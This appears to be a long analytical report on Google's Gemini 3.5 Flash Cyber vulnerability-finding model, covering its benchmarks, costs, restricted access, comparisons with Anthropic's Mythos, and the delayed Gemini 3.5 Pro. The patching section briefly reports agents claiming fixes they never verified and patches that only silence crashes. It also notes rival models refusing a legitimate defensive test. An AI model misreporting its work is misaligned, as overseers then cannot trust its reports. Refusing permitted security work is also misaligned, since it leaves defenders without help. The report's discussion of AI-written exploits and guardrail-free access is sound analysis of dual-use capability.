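Google has described the training only in outline. It used its OSV.dev database, which contains more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and more than ten years of its OSS-Fuzz results to select good examples.

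OSS-Fuzz records are unusually suitable for training because software can check a model's answers automatically. For each flaw, the service keeps an input that triggers it and tracks whether developers have fixed it, so the check can run the program on that input before and after the fix. Google hasn't said whether it used the records this way or how many examples it used.

Popa and Flynn also wrote that Google's models learn to use standard security tools and to read very large projects such as Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. Most of the Google tests described below used browser code.

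### Many cheap tries against one expensive try

Suppose that a model finds a particular flaw with probability p each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

Chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that finds a given flaw 20% of the time has a 67% chance of finding it at least once in five tries. That beats a single try by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Ten tries would raise the chance to 89%.

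Trying the cheaper model five times saves money only if the expensive model costs more than five times as much per try. Google has said that Flash Cyber costs less per token than larger models, but it hadn't published a price by July 23, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Ordinary 3.5 Flash gives some idea of the cost. It averaged $0.59 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8. Five tries with 3.5 Flash would therefore cost $2.95, well above the price of one with Opus. Stopping at the first confirmed success would help. With p at 20%, the average number of tries falls from 5 to 3.4, which brings the cost down to about $2. So at these prices, repeated calls don't clearly save money against Opus, though they could against a more expensive model. (The index covers general work,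 and the costs of a security scan could be quite different.)

There is good evidence that the approach can work for code. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version eight tries at each task and used the benchmark's visible tests to help pick the answer. The 32-billion-parameter version got one try.

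| Coding benchmark | 7B model, eight tries | 32B model, one try |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The small model was also 1.3 to 5.9 times faster, even with eight tries. But a version with only 3 billion parameters still did worse than the largest one on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench after eight tries.

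Extra tries added little delay in that experiment, partly because a chip serving one user has spare capacity and can generate several answers at once. Galanti and colleagues note that a cloud provider serving many customers has less spare capacity. Customers who pay by the token pay for every try, although caching can reduce the cost of sending the same code repeatedly.

Security work under a fixed budget shows a similar advantage for cheaper models. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, asked agents to find a flaw in a codebase, demonstrate it and fix it, with no hint about where it was. They varied how much each agent could spend per task:

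| Budget per task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| No limit | 34.1% | — | — |

Opus 4.5 had by far the highest price per token, and it hit the $10 limit in more than half of its runs. With a $2 limit, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded six times as often as Opus. Opus had the best result in the table when it had no spending limit, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the other two models without one. A company that scans every code change on a small budget might therefore choose a different model from a company that examines a critical program once a year.

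### When more tries stop helping

The formula overstates the benefit if some flaws are much harder for the model than others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard measure, pass@k, which applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results. Three cases, each with an average success rate of 20% on the first try, show why this matters:

- If the model has a 20% chance on every flaw, five tries find 67% of them.
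- If it has a 40% chance on half of the flaws and no chance on the rest, five tries find 46%.
- If it always finds a fifth of the flaws and never finds the others, five tries still find only 20%.

Real security tasks seem a lot like the last case. Shi and colleagues found that when an agent failed a task once, it "overwhelmingly" failed it again, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. A second try helped more when the agent received a summary of the first and an explanation of what had gone wrong. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%.

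Variety between tries helps too. Wang and colleagues ran four different agent programs on CyberGym, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The four solved 18.4% of the tasks between them, nearly twice as many as the best one solved alone. CodeMender gives calls different files to examine, which should make the calls less alike. Google hasn't explained how the calls differed in its own CyberGym test, where every call presumably had the same target.

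More tries also don't help if the system can't tell which answer is right. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 tries to 16 raised the share of geometry problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the selection method picked a correct answer stayed at 38%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found much the same in areas without an automatic check, where the gains with common selection methods levelled off after about 100 tries.

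An agent can confirm memory errors, such as buffer overflows, by running a program built with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report the error when it misuses memory. Sanitizers generally don't catch faulty business logic or many web security problems, so repeated calls to the model are probably less valuable for finding those.

Even a crash doesn't prove that an agent has found the target flaw. In their CyberGym runs, Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's input still crashed the program after developers had fixed that flaw. Most of these inputs had probably triggered some other flaw. They fail the benchmark but can still be useful to a defender, and some of the crashes led the researchers to previously unreported flaws.

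### The CyberGym result

CyberGym consists of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects written in C and C++. In the main version of the test, the agent gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

Google let CodeMender call Flash Cyber up to five times for each final report. Each call was presumably a whole agent session, since producing a working input usually takes many steps. Google described the result as competitive with significantly larger models. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) gives a score of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that this model surpassed the July one, so the July model's score must have been lower.

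The leading rivals had already scored above 80% on CyberGym, with 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

Google used scores reported by its rivals, and those companies may have used different agent programs and budgets. Such differences can change scores a lot. On the harder test by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 5.4% in OpenHands, another agent program.

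The number of attempts also differed. Popa and Flynn labelled the CyberGym chart "pass@1", which normally means success on a single attempt. The label is defensible because CodeMender submits only one final report, but it can use up to five attempts to produce that report. Anthropic reported a single attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks for at least one of its models, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website.

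The final score doesn't show how well Flash Cyber performs on a single call. Suppose the score were 80%. If the five calls were independent, every task were equally hard and CodeMender always recognised a success, each call would need to succeed only 28% of the time. If the calls almost always succeeded or failed together, a single call would score close to 80%. The score therefore measures CodeMender and Flash Cyber as a system. That is reasonable to test, since customers would be buying the system, but a fair comparison would give rival models five calls too, or the same budget.

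The model may also have seen CyberGym's flaws in training. They all come from OSS-Fuzz, and Google used OSS-Fuzz results in preparing the model without saying whether it had excluded the benchmark's flaws. Wang and colleagues tested four general-purpose models for signs of memorisation and found no significant difference in performance between flaws disclosed before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Shi and colleagues got a similar result on their own test. These results are reassuring about general-purpose models, but much less so about a model that Google specialised with data from the benchmark's source.

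Memorisation affects some security tests. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) tested several AI systems, including 3.5 Flash, and found that agents sometimes recalled a project's published patch instead of working out a fix.

CyberGym also gives the agent a description of the flaw, which makes the task much easier. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the targets with the description and only 3.5% without it. A high score therefore shows that a system can confirm a known type of flaw in a known area of the code, which is only part of finding flaws in an unfamiliar program.

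### Tests on browser code

Google's other three tests are better evidence of what the extra training achieved. They more closely resemble a real search for software flaws, and two of them measured success on a single attempt.

Google's Big Sleep team built the first of these tests. Big Sleep is an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, which Google developed with DeepMind and Project Zero, its team of security researchers. The test covers critical, hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Apple's Safari browser. Google says Flash Cyber did significantly better than 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Since 3.6 Flash is better at general programming than 3.5 Flash, the result suggests that security training helped more than the general improvements in 3.6 Flash.

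Google ran Flash Cyber without safety guardrails in this test. It didn't say whether it had also removed them from the two ordinary models. If it hadn't, some of the gap could come from their refusals rather than a difference in skill.

For the second test, Google used the system that scans new commits (sets of code changes) to Chrome. A cheap, fast model is most attractive for this kind of work because developers submit changes constantly and each one needs a check. Flash Cyber again did significantly better than 3.5 Flash. Nobody had publicly disclosed the flaws, so the models couldn't have learned about them from published reports or patches. Memorisation is therefore less of a concern in this test than in CyberGym.

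The third test, on V8, is the only one of the three for which Popa and Flynn gave exact counts in their text. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, in Chrome. Google gave each model the same number of calls and counted the different issues it could confirm:

| Model | Unique confirmed issues in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
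| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Flash Cyber found 17% more issues than 3.5 Flash and 53% more than Opus 4.6. It found 19 more issues than Opus, but ordinary 3.5 Flash found 11 more than Opus without the security training, so that training accounts for only 8 of the 19. An 8-issue lead in a single comparison is small and could be partly luck.

Flash Cyber found 55 issues, including 10 that neither of the other models found. It therefore shared at most 45 with 3.5 Flash, which found 47, so Flash Cyber missed at least two issues that another model caught, and possibly many more. A team that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would do better to use several models.

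Comparing the models at an equal number of calls rather than at equal cost probably put Google at a disadvantage. If a call to Flash Cyber is cheaper than one to Opus, the same budget would buy more Flash Cyber calls, and Google reported that Flash Cyber kept finding new flaws as the number of calls rose. A test at equal cost would have been more relevant to Google's argument about price, and might well have shown a larger lead for Flash Cyber.

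Google's choice of rival models may also have helped it. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's latest model. Google said that it left newer rival models out of the Chrome commit test because their guardrails made them refuse the task. Defenders can't use a model that refuses, but a refusal doesn't show that the model would have found fewer flaws. The V8 test also included no OpenAI model. On the test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had found and fixed a flaw in 65.9% of tasks with a $10 limit, compared with 37.9% for Opus 4.6.

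Chrome and V8 are also Google's own software, and Google trains its models to work on Chromium. Flash Cyber could have a smaller advantage on code that its training covered less.

### How good the patches are

All four tests measure how well a model finds or reproduces flaws. Google published no score for how well 3.5 Flash Cyber fixes them. It did publish one for the later 3.8 Flash Cyber, which scored 47.2% on the patching benchmark CWE-Bench.

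Finding a flaw is usually harder than fixing it. When Shi and colleagues gave agents an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 83.0% of the flaws. When it had to find the flaw as well, it succeeded on 43.8% of the tasks. A model that is better at finding flaws could therefore improve the whole process a lot, even if its patches were no better.

But passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the successful patches only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place. They also saw agents claim to have fixed a flaw without verifying the fix. CodeMender's automatic checks should catch some of these failures, and the developer's review is meant to catch the rest.

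Google says it already uses Flash Cyber in CodeMender to find and fix flaws in its own code, including Chrome, Android and YouTube. But TechRepublic noted that Google had not published its false-positive rate, how many patches developers accepted or how often patches broke something else. Those figures would be more useful to a security team than another CyberGym score, because they would show how much work CodeMender leaves for people.

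## Restricted access to Flash Cyber and the comparison with Anthropic's Mythos

Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber because a model that can find and confirm flaws for defenders can also help attackers. Anthropic had done much the same in April with Claude Mythos Preview, and the press soon called Google's model a "Mythos rival". The two models compete for similar customers. On the one benchmark with scores for both model lines, Flash Cyber was clearly behind Mythos 5 in July, and Google did not catch up until it released its next security model in September.

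### Google's terms and the separate CodeMender preview

Google planned to offer Flash Cyber first to governments and trusted partners, in a pilot available only through CodeMender, and to expand access over time. Popa and Flynn said the aim was to help defenders fix serious flaws before attackers could exploit them. TechRepublic noted that Google hadn't published its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release. Google also offered no standalone API, so partners couldn't connect the model to their own agent software.

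Offering the model only through CodeMender probably makes it harder to misuse, because CodeMender takes a codebase and works towards a patch. Someone with direct access to the model could ask it to help attack another organisation's systems.

The pilot is separate from the CodeMender preview for business customers, which Google opened on the same day and which uses public models. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that customers can get the preview through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform or as part of AI Threat Defense, a Google Cloud security product. Google Cloud's chief operating officer had promoted AI Threat Defense in May, arguing that no single model will catch everything (deSouza, 2026).

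In July, Google limited the preview to selected customers, who could use it for testing but not in production. By September, any Google Cloud customer could use CodeMender with public models, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

### Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in April 2026. Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to its broader ability to understand and change complex software. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic also said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

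Anthropic didn't release Mythos publicly, but gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google itself among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

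On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology requests. Those who already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passed cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*.

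By July, Anthropic had a public model with strong safeguards and a restricted one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI had a restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alongside its general-purpose GPT-5.5.

### Size, price and access

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Anthropic's Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Flash model with extra security training | General-purpose model |
| Size | Undisclosed; Google calls it "lightweight" | Undisclosed |
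| Users in July | None outside Google at launch; governments and trusted partners "soon" | Glasswing participants and US government cyber defenders |
| How customers use it | Only inside CodeMender | Mythos Preview: through Anthropic's API and three cloud platforms, including Google's |
| Input price, per million tokens | Unpublished; $1.50 for ordinary 3.5 Flash | $25 for Mythos Preview, $10 for Mythos 5 |
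| Evidence at launch | Four tests and examples from Google's own use | Mythos Preview: 244-page system card and a technical write-up |

Flash Cyber is almost certainly much smaller than Mythos. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published a parameter count, the usual measure of size, so this conclusion rests on price and on the companies' descriptions. LLM Stats, a website that tracks AI models, described Mythos Preview as larger than any previous Claude model.

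Anthropic's June price cut weakened Google's argument for calling a cheap model many times instead of an expensive one once. Suppose that Flash Cyber costs the same as ordinary 3.5 Flash and that each call uses a million uncached input tokens and 50,000 output tokens:

- Five calls to Flash Cyber would cost $9.75.
- One call to Mythos Preview, at $25 for input and $125 for output, would cost $31.25.
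- One call to Mythos 5 would cost $12.50, if its output costs $50 per million tokens, the price that *Behold Mythos!* gives for Fable 5.

Five Flash Cyber calls would therefore have cost less than a third as much as one call to Mythos Preview, but nearly four-fifths as much as one call to Mythos 5. The actual difference depends on how many tokens each model uses and what Google charges its partners.

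Glasswing participants can integrate Mythos into their own tools, which suits security teams with expert staff. CodeMender includes tools to build the program, confirm a flaw and test a patch, so it may suit an organisation that couldn't develop those itself.

### Whether Flash Cyber was a "Mythos rival"

Constantin described Flash Cyber in a headline as "aimed straight at Anthropic". Popa and Flynn don't name Mythos, but they present Flash Cyber as an alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models", and Mythos is the obvious example.

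The only shared test is CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws. Agentpedia, an AI reference site, gives the scores from a chart Google published in September, and SiliconANGLE's figures for 3.8 Flash Cyber and Mythos 5 match Agentpedia's.

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (September) | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
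| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | 77.5% |

The July model trailed Mythos 5 by 6.3 percentage points, or about 95 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 by about 4 points. If Flash Cyber's 77.5% comes from the July setup, which allowed up to five calls per report, it trailed even with that advantage. If the score comes from single calls, the whole system would have scored higher. Google had called the July result "competitive" with larger models, but it was below every rival in Google's own chart.

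CyberGym also doesn't test whether a model can exploit flaws, one of the skills Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview. A CyberGym task ends when the agent crashes the program, and turning a crash into control of a computer is a further and often much harder step. Google published no exploitation score for 3.5 Flash Cyber, so the two models can't be compared on this skill.

Google's tests on browser code don't show how Flash Cyber compares with Mythos either, because the only Anthropic model Google names in them is the older, cheaper Claude Opus 4.6. Google had access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner and could perhaps have included it, but the terms of that access may have prevented it from publishing results.

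In July, "Mythos rival" fairly described the market Google was aiming for with Flash Cyber, but the published evidence didn't show that the model was as capable as Mythos.

### 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind Program

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on September 2, six weeks after 3.5 Flash Cyber. The new model scored 8.7 points higher on CyberGym than its predecessor and 2.4 points higher than Mythos 5. The lead over Mythos is too small to mean much because companies run the test differently, but Google had clearly closed the gap from July.

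Google also reported results from outside CyberGym:

- On an internal test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time. CyberGym covers only C and C++.
- On the patching benchmark CWE-Bench, its 47.2% was close to the 47.8% of a leading frontier model that Google didn't name, at a much lower cost.
- Google's Chrome security team found that it produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models.
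- Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, found that it detected more weaknesses than other leading models in a simulated attack test, at between a fifth and a half of the cost.

The Chrome and Wiz results come from within Google's own business. Even so, the patching results fill a gap in the July evidence.

Google also changed how it separated its public and restricted models. In July, it made Flash Cyber by giving 3.5 Flash extra training. In September, it said that 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber shared the same core and that cybersecurity training had improved both. The Cyber version has looser safeguards on security work, which is Google's stated reason for restricting it. This arrangement is close to Anthropic's approach with Fable and Mythos, and it makes Google rely more on safeguards to keep attackers from misusing the public model.

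Google released the new model with a permanent access scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and makers of widely used software. Flynn said more than 650 partners were participating at launch. That is about three times as many as in Glasswing, but the numbers aren't quite comparable because, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only some Fairwind partners get the cyber models.

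The rules are much more detailed than anything Google published in July:

- Google runs background checks on applicants, covering their security history and record of ethical conduct.
- Only a partner's internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams can use the model. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.)
- Partners have to require secure logins, track employees' use, and not share or resell access.
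- They can carry out dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised attack simulations, but only for defence or academic research.

Google then used Fairwind for the initial release of larger, general-purpose models. It offered Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders on October 1 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*) and did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). It later released both models more widely.

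Kavukcuoglu announced the next model on November 18 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) reports that Google released the general version of Neon broadly and planned to give Fairwind partners a cyber version within days. Google reported that the cyber version scored 76% on the hard tier of AutoBaxBench.

### The case for restricting access

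The best argument for restricting 3.5 Flash Cyber is its record inside Google. In two hours, Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used it to find flaws in public APIs that would let an attacker run code remotely, along with a memory error in a sensitive production service. According to Popa and Flynn, the model then wrote an exploit for the production service that worked every time.

That exploit bypassed two standard defences. Address space layout randomisation loads parts of a program at unpredictable memory locations, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Write XOR Execute prevents a program from running code in memory that it can also write to, so an attacker can't simply insert new instructions and run them. A model that can bypass both can help attackers as well as defenders.

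Flash Cyber's low price adds to the danger because it makes repeated attempts affordable. That helps attackers at least as much as defenders, since an attacker may need only one working exploit, while a defender has to find and fix every serious flaw.

Restricting access also lets a developer give defenders a more useful model than it could safely give the public. A security team can't do its job with a model that treats every request for an exploit as an attack. Newer rival models refused to do Google's Chrome test, for example. A developer that checks who its users are can relax the guardrails behind such refusals.

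Flynn described early access as an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers can use the new capabilities. Glasswing's first partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released a public model of the same class.

### Objections and replies

Restrictions by Google and Anthropic don't stop attackers from using other models. An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor or block them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* that by November 2026, Google had found malware that used AI to find flaws, write exploits and attack targets without human help.

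Supporters of restricted release can reply that if attackers already have capable AI, defenders need early access to better models more urgently. A restriction only has to keep the strongest models away from attackers long enough for defenders to use them.

Attackers can also steal access to commercial models, which is why Fairwind's rules on logins and sharing matter. Udinmwen reported that criminals have been hijacking cloud AI accounts, running up bills of $100,000 a day and reselling the access. A stolen account at a Fairwind partner would be worth more than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser.

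A head start can also end as soon as a defender publishes a fix, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google found that AI tools can now do this in minutes, which leaves almost no time to install a patch. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses the shift to autonomous attacks to promote its own AI defences. But finding flaws faster doesn't help a hospital that takes weeks to update its computers, and it could make things worse by giving attackers more published patches to study. The benefit is much clearer for services that a company runs itself, and for software that updates automatically, such as Chrome.

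Many defenders don't get access. Small companies and volunteer software projects are less likely to qualify than banks and governments, and they often have fewer security staff. Google says that fixing widely used software protects everyone who depends on it, and that others can use CodeMender with public models. Google's own V8 test, in which ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 issues and Flash Cyber found 55, suggests that the public option was fairly good in July.

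That small gap also weakens the case for restricting Flash Cyber, because attackers could use ordinary 3.5 Flash too. How much depends on how well the public model's safeguards work, and Google hasn't published a measure of that for 3.5 Flash.

The gap between restricted and public models has remained small. Google DeepMind reports that Neon, a public model, scored 90.5% on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro. Carbon had scored 88.2% when Google limited it to vetted defenders three weeks earlier. Safeguards may keep Neon's public users from getting its full performance, but if they fail, the defenders' head start with Carbon was only about three weeks.

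The hardest objection to answer is that the developer decides who gets protected. Google checks applicants against its own criteria, and they apply through their Google Cloud account team, so a hospital that uses another cloud provider may have to become a Google customer to get access. This gives Google a commercial interest in whom it accepts. Anthropic sells Mythos on rival cloud platforms and included competitors among Glasswing's first partners, which reduces this problem, but it still picks the participants.

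If the model is dangerous, someone has to vet its users, and the developer is well placed to monitor use and cut off access. Governments could play a larger role in choosing who can use the model, and Anthropic has said it is deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Greater government involvement would reduce the commercial conflict of interest but could favour one country's defenders over another's.

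By September, all three companies had announced security models and access programmes, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). An organisation that one company turns down can therefore apply to another, but a small software project could easily fail to qualify for any of the programmes.

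## The delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro and the move to Gemini 4

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It promised the model for June 2026, was still testing it in July, and released Gemini 4 in October instead. It doesn't seem to have announced that it had cancelled 3.5 Pro. Between July and September, it released 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. On the Artificial Analysis index, 3.8 Flash scored 7 points higher than 3.6 Flash.

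### From "next month" to "as soon as it's ready"

Many people expected Google to release 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference on May 19. Instead, chief executive Sundar Pichai told the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you," according to Westfield's *I/O 2026* (2026). Pichai didn't explain the wait, but said the model was already "showing great improvements". In a blog post the same day, Google said it was using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it the following month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

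Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. On July 16, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule while Google tried to improve it, particularly at coding. It was only about two weeks past the date Google had given publicly, so "months" probably refers to an earlier internal plan.

Google didn't dispute the delay. Babu reported that a spokesperson told Reuters the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". Government involvement is another possible cause of the delay, since OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 after a delay that followed government requests over national security. But the reports on 3.5 Pro attributed its delay to weaknesses in the model's abilities, and Google never said that the government was holding it up.

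On July 21, Google repeated that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and promised a broad release "as soon as it's ready", but gave no new date. The next day, on parent company Alphabet's earnings call, Pichai talked mostly about Gemini 4. He said Google was putting a lot of its computing power and effort into competing with the models that would be at the frontier when Gemini 4 came out, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

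### What insiders said went wrong

Bloomberg's account came from ten unnamed current and former employees. One said that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding and that the results were disappointing. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, took this to mean that development had partly started over after I/O. At the least, Google was still changing the model's training at the end of June, the month in which it had promised to release it.

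Google's statements support the part about coding. In May, Pichai said Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding. According to Search Engine Journal, he linked this to Google's lack of a coding product like those that supply its rivals with data. When developers use a company's coding agent, the company can see which tasks the agent fails and which changes developers accept, and can use some of that data to train the next model. A company with fewer such users therefore learns more slowly. On the July call, Pichai again said coding needed work.

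Employees also described problems with how Google worked. According to Li's summary of the Bloomberg report, some engineers believed people should write all important code, and staff faced limits on how much they could use internal AI tools. DeepMind, Google Cloud and the Android team each had their own public coding products. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees blamed the delays partly on poor morale, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

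These problems may well have slowed Google down, but they can't fully explain the delay, because Google was about to release three Flash models in six weeks with the same morale and divided teams.

The Wall Street Journal gave a more specific reason, reporting that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). This fits well with Bloomberg's account. If the new training data didn't help much with coding, a Pro candidate could easily have ended up too close in performance to Flash, whose main strength over older Gemini models was agentic coding.

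Google's Flash models also kept improving. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in August. A hypothetical Pro candidate from July that scored 57 on the same version would have led the best public Flash model by 5 points that month and by 1 point in mid-August, then trailed by 2 points in early September. Few customers would pay Pro prices for such a small and brief lead.

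### Whether Google cancelled it

In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis stated as fact on August 7 that Google had "silently canceled" 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 instead. They cited no source alongside the claim. They also repeated their July estimate, based on "industry chatter", that 3.5 Pro was roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. No published test of 3.5 Pro exists to check that rumour against.

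Their article followed a change of leadership at Google DeepMind on August 5. Kan and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stopped running it day to day and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of the three people leading Gemini, left to start a company. Kan and colleagues argued that people excited about the next Gemini wouldn't do this. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the changes are weak evidence about one particular model.

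Google neither confirmed nor denied the cancellation. It declined to discuss what would happen to 3.5 Pro when it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*. Axios raised the possibility that Google would skip to Gemini 4. Shao noted that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" in early September.

On September 1, Google Cloud announced a video feature for "Gemini 3.5 Pro and later models". But in the Gemini API notes for the same day, Google listed the feature for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and didn't mention 3.5 Pro. Google Cloud may have written the announcement when Google still expected to have 3.5 Pro by then.

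Google's API changelog has no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro up to October 13, the day Gemini 4 became generally available. A copy of the later entries, in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), has none from October 27 to December 3, and Google Cloud's notes for the two weeks in between don't announce it either. In mid-November, the only Pro model that Google Cloud supported for its discounted Deferred tier was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still in preview nine months after its release.

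SemiAnalysis was therefore right that 3.5 Pro wouldn't come out. It is still unclear whether Google had decided by August 7 not to release it. The company may have kept testing candidates for weeks and given up only when Gemini 4 was nearly ready.

### Why the small models kept improving

Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Because computing power is limited, this makes it easier for several research teams to try different ideas at the same time.

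A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that trying an idea on Pro takes five times as much computing power as trying it on Flash, and that one idea in ten brings a worthwhile gain. A budget that covers 20 experiments on Flash covers only 4 on Pro. The chance of at least one success is 88% for Flash and 34% for Pro. (The numbers are invented, and some ideas that work on Flash will carry over to Pro.)

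Google also needed chips to serve its customers. Its model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first quarter and 10 billion before that, and Google said its computing power remained constrained. A larger model generally needs more computing power for each token, so a popular Pro model would have taken capacity away from Flash, which would be hard to justify if Pro were only slightly better.

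Kan and colleagues attribute the shortage to Google's priorities. They estimate that Google will sell Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs (its own AI chips) that it ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. Pichai said on the July call that Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was what it needed to compete at the frontier.

The planned sales can't explain why Google missed its June date, because they start in July. Chips that Google was already renting to Anthropic could have contributed, since Kan and colleagues put their number in the hundreds of thousands. But Pichai's answer suggests a simpler explanation for what happened after June, which is that Google gave Gemini 4 priority over 3.5 Pro for chips. Pichai said that the next generation would need "much larger base models". If Google believed that, continuing to work on 3.5 Pro meant using scarce computing power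 on a base model it already considered too small. This was probably the main reason Google gave up on 3.5 Pro.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash

On the July call, Pichai also said Google wanted to release Flash models almost monthly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 23 days after 3.6 Flash, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later.

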